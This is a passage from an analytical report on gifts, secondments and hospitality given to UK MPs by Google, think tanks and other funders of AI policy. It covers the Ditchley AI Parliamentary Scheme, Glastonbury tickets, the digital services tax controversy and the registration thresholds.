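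Clifford said that the role was unpaid and that he had attended no board meetings and given no advice on any AI company. DSIT said he had declared all relevant interests to the department. If so, DSIT was at fault for leaving the role out of the public version.

In March 2025, Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* published a fuller list, obtained through a freedom of information request. It showed other omissions, including stakes in 449 technology companies held by Entrepreneur First, the investment firm Clifford co-founded. Officials decided how much the public could see of Clifford's interests, whereas MPs are personally responsible for what they register.

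### Think tanks and other funders of AI policy

The think tank Labour Together lent far more staff than Faculty did. In early 2024 it was paying for seven people in the offices of six Labour frontbenchers, with a total registered value of about £225,000, according to openDemocracy's list. The list doesn't mention AI work for any of the seven. openDemocracy also found that Kyle's secondee from Public Digital was a Labour Together policy fellow, a link that his register entries didn't show.

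The Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank and consultancy, gave Kyle the smallest donation of the six. It later gave DSIT more substantial support, paying for Tom Westgarth, one of its senior policy advisers, to work there for 11 months from November 2024. He advised on delivering the AI Opportunities Action Plan. His secondment is not in the MPs' register because the institute lent him to a department rather than to an MP.

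Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, told openDemocracy that such appointments bring in officials who "know how to do Big Tech's bidding". The government replied that secondments bring in expertise from universities and industry, and that its usual ethics rules apply to secondees. The institute pointed out that Westgarth had announced the job publicly.

Philanthropic funding is harder to trace. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a large American funder of AI safety work, while the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI campaign for stricter controls on advanced AI. If any of them gave an MP staff or travel worth more than the thresholds, the MP would have to name the donor, but ordinary meetings and briefings don't appear in the register. Web searches can't establish whether Coefficient Giving or ControlAI has funded an MP. That would require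 searching every edition of the register, under old as well as current names. Even then, a grant that reached an MP through a think tank might appear only under the think tank's name.

Tom Tugendhat, a Conservative MP and former security minister, visited San Francisco from 3 to 8 May 2026 on a trip paid for by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. The trip cost £11,868.70, about nine-tenths of it for flights, according to his register entry (UK Parliament, 2026). The stated purpose was "Attending meetings organised by Hudson Institute."

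Tugendhat's meetings may have been about AI, since OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, but they could also have been about defence, China or something else. The form asks for the purpose of a visit, but not who the MP met. Some entries include more detail. When Kyle went to San Francisco in 2019 with an APPG on new technology, he named the 13 companies that had sponsored it, including Oracle, Uber and Samsung. Journalists later used freedom of information law to find out what Kyle had discussed with Amazon as a minister. They can't do the same for Tugendhat's meetings, because that law doesn't cover individual MPs.

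## Google's hospitality and its AI scheme for MPs

Google's gifts to MPs are worth much less than Rishi Sunak's pay or Peter Kyle's secondments. Most of the recent ones are tickets to music events. The gift most directly linked to AI policy was a place on the AI Parliamentary Scheme, which Google funded and the think tank Demos organised to educate MPs about AI.

### The AI Parliamentary Scheme

The scheme's stated aim was to help MPs develop "effective scrutiny" of AI, including its opportunities, risks and effects on society. In April 2025 six MPs spent a night at Ditchley Park, an 18th-century country house in Oxfordshire that hosts political conferences. *Artificial intelligence, artificial support*, Solomon Hughes's column in the left-wing newspaper the Morning Star, reported that each had registered accommodation, hospitality and travel worth £400 to £600. The six were the Conservatives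 Helen Whately, David Davis, John Whittingdale, Peter Fortune and Damian Hinds, and the Labour backbencher Kenneth Stevenson.

Hinds valued his stay at £435. His entry, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Damian Hinds Financial Disclosures*, names Google UK as the donor and mentions Demos only in the description. If he had named Demos as the donor, a search by company would have missed the gift.

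Demos said it had invited all 650 MPs. The Labour MP Dawn Butler, who announced in January 2025 that she was sponsoring the scheme, said 30 were joining. Butler did not go to the scheme's overnight event at Ditchley and, if her figure was right, neither did most members. Members would not have had to register a free seminar with lunch, because it would almost certainly have cost less than £300 a head.

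Hughes argued that MPs scrutinising AI should ask whether it needs heavier regulation and whether the industry is overselling it. He didn't believe a scheme funded by Google would help them do so. As evidence that Google was unsuitable, he cited the AI summaries above its search results, which can be wrong, and its decision in February 2025 to drop a promise not to use AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms.

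These are good reasons for MPs to question Google, but they don't show what happened at Ditchley, where the speakers may have raised the same points. Neither Hughes's column nor Hinds's entry names the speakers or shows whether Demos or Google chose them. Google mostly gained goodwill if Demos had full control of the programme, but if Google helped to set it, Google was briefing MPs who might later vote on how to regulate the company.

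There is a good case for teaching MPs about AI, but a weaker one for letting an AI company pay for it. Parliament could easily afford the six stays, which would have cost £3,600 even at £600 each, although Demos's own costs would have been extra.

It is unclear whether the scheme continued in 2026. Some of the MPs involved have remained active on AI. APPG AI's *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists Butler as a vice-chair and Hinds and Fortune as members. Butler also chaired a debate on AI safety in December 2025, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), but the chair of such a debate keeps order and doesn't argue a case.

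None of this shows that the scheme changed anyone's mind. Butler became a vice-chair of the group in January 2024, a year before she announced her sponsorship, and had already warned that AI risked "automating discrimination". A fair test would compare what members said about AI in Parliament before and after they joined. It would also need a comparison group of MPs with a similar interest in AI, because MPs who accept such an invitation probably already care about the subject.

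### Festival and awards tickets

Google's hospitality at the Glastonbury music festival in June 2025 was worth at least four times as much as the night at Ditchley. mySociety's *Reading the registers* highlighted the six MPs who went, most of them as guests of YouTube. Their entries total £14,913.42.

| MP | Party | Registered value | Who benefited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Curtis | Labour | £3,965.92 | Curtis and a member of staff |
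| Dan Aldridge | Labour | £2,908.02 | Aldridge alone |
| Jake Richards | Labour | £2,908.02 | Richards and at least one other person |
| Fred Thomas | Labour | £2,090.84 | Thomas alone |
| Steve Race | Labour | £1,982.84 | Race alone |
| Nusrat Ghani | Conservative | £1,057.78 | Ghani alone |

Anyone who added up only the gifts would get £12,005.40, because Aldridge's is a donation in the data from UK Parliament (2025).

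Admission accounts for a small part of these sums. Steerpike (2025) reported in the Spectator diary item *Lefty MPs accept Glastonbury tickets in freebie U-turn* that two MPs who spoke at the festival had registered their free tickets at £390 each. Ghani's ticket and hospitality cost almost three times as much, and Aldridge's package cost more than seven times as much (UK Parliament, 2025).

The values may come from a common price list. Race's package cost about £925 more than Ghani's, and Aldridge's cost about £925 more than Race's, so the difference could be an optional extra such as a night's accommodation. But UK Parliament (2025) records that Richards shared a benefit worth exactly as much as the one Aldridge received alone. Either the same sum covered different things or one of the two MPs registered the benefit incorrectly.

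Only Race gave a reason for going, saying that he attended as an MP for the region and as chair of the APPG for the Great South West (UK Parliament). Aldridge and Thomas also represent seats in the south-west, but the other three do not (UK Parliament, 2025). None of the six entries mentions AI, and YouTube has an obvious commercial reason to be at a music festival.

Among MPs who received gifts in the year after the 2024 election, the median total was £1,208, according to PA analysis reported by de Wolfe in *MPs declare more than £1m of gifts and hospitality*. Five of the six Glastonbury entries exceed that for a single weekend. Google is still a modest donor compared with football clubs and governing bodies, which gave MPs more than £70,000 of tickets and hospitality that year.

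Google also takes MPs to the BRIT Awards, the British music industry's annual prizes, and took Kyle in 2022. One MP's entry on Consolidate lists a ticket and hospitality from YouTube in March 2024, valued at £1,350. Rosie Wrighting, a Labour MP, registered £550 of travel and hospitality for the February 2026 ceremony, according to UK Parliament. Beyond the Vote's *Register of interests* lists Google entries for Curtis on the same day and on 9 December 2025. With Glastonbury, Curtis had three gifts from Google in about eight months.

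The smallest recent entry is from Gagan Mohindra, a Conservative MP. In June 2026 Google paid £160 for two people to watch England play Ghana at BOXPARK, a food and events venue in Croydon (UK Parliament, 2026). That is well below the £300 threshold for registration, and the entry includes no reason for registering it. He may have received other gifts from Google that year that took the total over the threshold, or he may just have been cautious.

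### The digital services tax

The most serious accusation about Google's hospitality concerns tax rather than AI. In 2023, openDemocracy's *Labour figures took £10,000 gifts from Google and YouTube* linked the gifts to Labour's decision to drop a planned rise in the digital services tax. The tax, introduced in 2020, takes 2% of the UK income of businesses such as search engines and social media platforms. In August 2022 Jonathan Reynolds and Rachel Reeves, then the shadow business secretary and shadow chancellor, called for raising it to 10% to fund tax cuts for small businesses.

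The main events all took place in the first half of 2023:

- In January, Google gave Keir Starmer and a member of his staff a dinner worth £380 during the World Economic Forum.
- In February, Google took several Labour advisers to the BRIT Awards, including the party's executive director of policy and its head of domestic policy.
- On 5 June, Reynolds was still talking about the tax rise.
- Later in June, Reynolds went to Glastonbury as a guest of YouTube with his wife, who was also his senior parliamentary assistant. He valued the package at £3,377. Starmer's political director went too.
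- On 26 June, the day after the festival ended, The Times reported that Labour had dropped the policy.

openDemocracy estimated that shadow cabinet members and their staff had accepted nearly £10,000 in gifts from Google. The three sums it itemised (Reynolds's package, Starmer's dinner and a £1,170 BRIT Awards ticket for another adviser) come to £4,927, so about half the total rests on estimates for the other guests.

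Reynolds declined to comment. Labour said the higher rate was always a temporary measure for 2022/23 and 2023/24, to cut business rates and help high streets. openDemocracy replied that Labour had dropped the plan before 2023/24 began, and that Reynolds had listed it in June among the priorities of a future Labour government. If Labour meant financial years, the first objection fails, because 2023/24 began in April, before Labour dropped the plan. The second objection is harder to answer. Labour didn't respond to either.

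Still, the sequence doesn't show that the gifts changed the policy. The newspaper report appeared so soon after Glastonbury that Labour may well have decided before Reynolds arrived. The BRIT Awards trip could more plausibly have influenced the policy, since the guests included senior policy staff, but Reynolds was still promoting the tax rise almost four months later. Reeves, who was responsible for Labour's tax policy, isn't among the Google guests openDemocracy lists.

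Other explanations are possible. Opposition parties often abandon tax rises as an election approaches, and Reeves had already distanced herself from some of Labour's nationalisation plans. openDemocracy estimated that the tax rise was worth about £3 billion to the public, which gave Google a strong motive to oppose it. But Google has other ways to lobby, so even if it did persuade Labour, the tickets may have had little to do with it. Proof would require internal Labour papers or an account from someone involved in the decision.

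Nick Dearden of the campaign group Global Justice Now told openDemocracy that big business had "far too much access to senior opposition politicians". That criticism doesn't depend on proving that the access changed policy. Google had spent time with several people close to Labour's leadership while the party was proposing to raise the company's taxes.

### Who pays for the all-party group on AI

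MPs also meet technology companies through APPG AI, the all-party parliamentary group on artificial intelligence. Allison Gardner, a Labour MP, and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, chair it. Big Innovation Centre, a London organisation, is the group's secretariat and runs its programme. APPG AI plans at least six evidence sessions a year and four meetings of an advisory board that reviews its strategy and direction.

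The board includes Meta's director of public policy for Northern Europe and staff from BT, Santander and Deloitte. It also has members from universities and the Future of Life Institute, but none from Google.

Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence APPG* lists seven organisations that paid Big Innovation Centre for its work as the group's secretariat in the year to January 2025: Brunel University London, the British Standards Institution, Deloitte, EY, PwC and the law firms CMS and Osborne Clarke. Microsoft and Oracle were among 13 funders in 2020, but Google isn't in any of the published lists. Most of the recent funders are professional firms, which can earn money by advising clients on AI and its regulation.

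The current funders are harder to identify. Four of the seven (Brunel, the British Standards Institution, CMS and Deloitte) have someone on the 2026 advisory board, but that doesn't prove they still pay.

Parallel Parliament's version of the separate register for all-party groups lists payers and dates but not amounts. An MP who only attends the group's meetings does not have to register anything personally, so Hinds's own entries show the night Google paid for but not who has funded APPG AI.

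Big Innovation Centre has marketed the group to business as a way to influence policy. Its *2021 APPG AI Membership* (2023) promised members an "opportunity to impact" the political and regulatory future of emerging technologies. But the group's 2026 brochure describes its advice to Parliament as "impartial". mySociety calls such groups "key sites for lobbying", although they can also be useful forums for discussion.

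APPG AI has two advantages over the Google scheme. It doesn't rely on a single company for money, and it publishes transcripts and videos of its meetings, so outsiders can judge whether the speakers were balanced. Demos and Google could have answered much of Hughes's criticism by publishing transcripts and videos from Ditchley.

### The £300 threshold

An MP could go alone to three football evenings like Mohindra's in a year, at £80 each, without registering any of them, because the total would be under the £300 threshold. Google could in theory spend £300 a year on each of the 650 MPs, or £195,000 in total, without appearing in the register.

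Ministers face a lower threshold, as the government's *Register of Ministers’ Gifts and Hospitality* (2025) covers gifts worth more than £140 that they receive as ministers, and hospitality above a minimal level. Starmer's government also began publishing the register monthly instead of quarterly. mySociety has criticised Parliament's rules for lagging behind the civil service's, citing as an example a football ticket that David Lammy registered in 2026.

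Cutting the MPs' threshold to £140 would be simple and would reveal more small gifts, but it would mean more paperwork for MPs. It would not have affected the Ditchley or Glastonbury entries, which were already well over £300. It would also reveal little about a cheap seminar, where a company might have a better chance of influencing AI policy than at a concert.

The public relations industry's professional body has also called for change. Alastair McCapra, chief executive of the Chartered Institute of Public Relations, warned of a "full-blown crisis of legitimacy" and said the culture of hospitality created a perception of corruption, according to de Wolfe. He asked government and business to be more transparent but didn't propose a new threshold.

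A stricter option would be to limit the gifts themselves. mySociety has asked whether tickets from third parties are worse than tickets from the venue. There is a good argument that they are, because a festival that invites an MP to speak has a reason to let them in, whereas a technology company that buys the ticket is mainly paying for time with the MP. A ban on third-party tickets would have stopped all six Glastonbury packages but still allowed the festival to admit its speakers free. It would need an exception for educational events, because it could otherwise stop charities from inviting MPs to conferences. Google could argue that Ditchley qualified for that exception.
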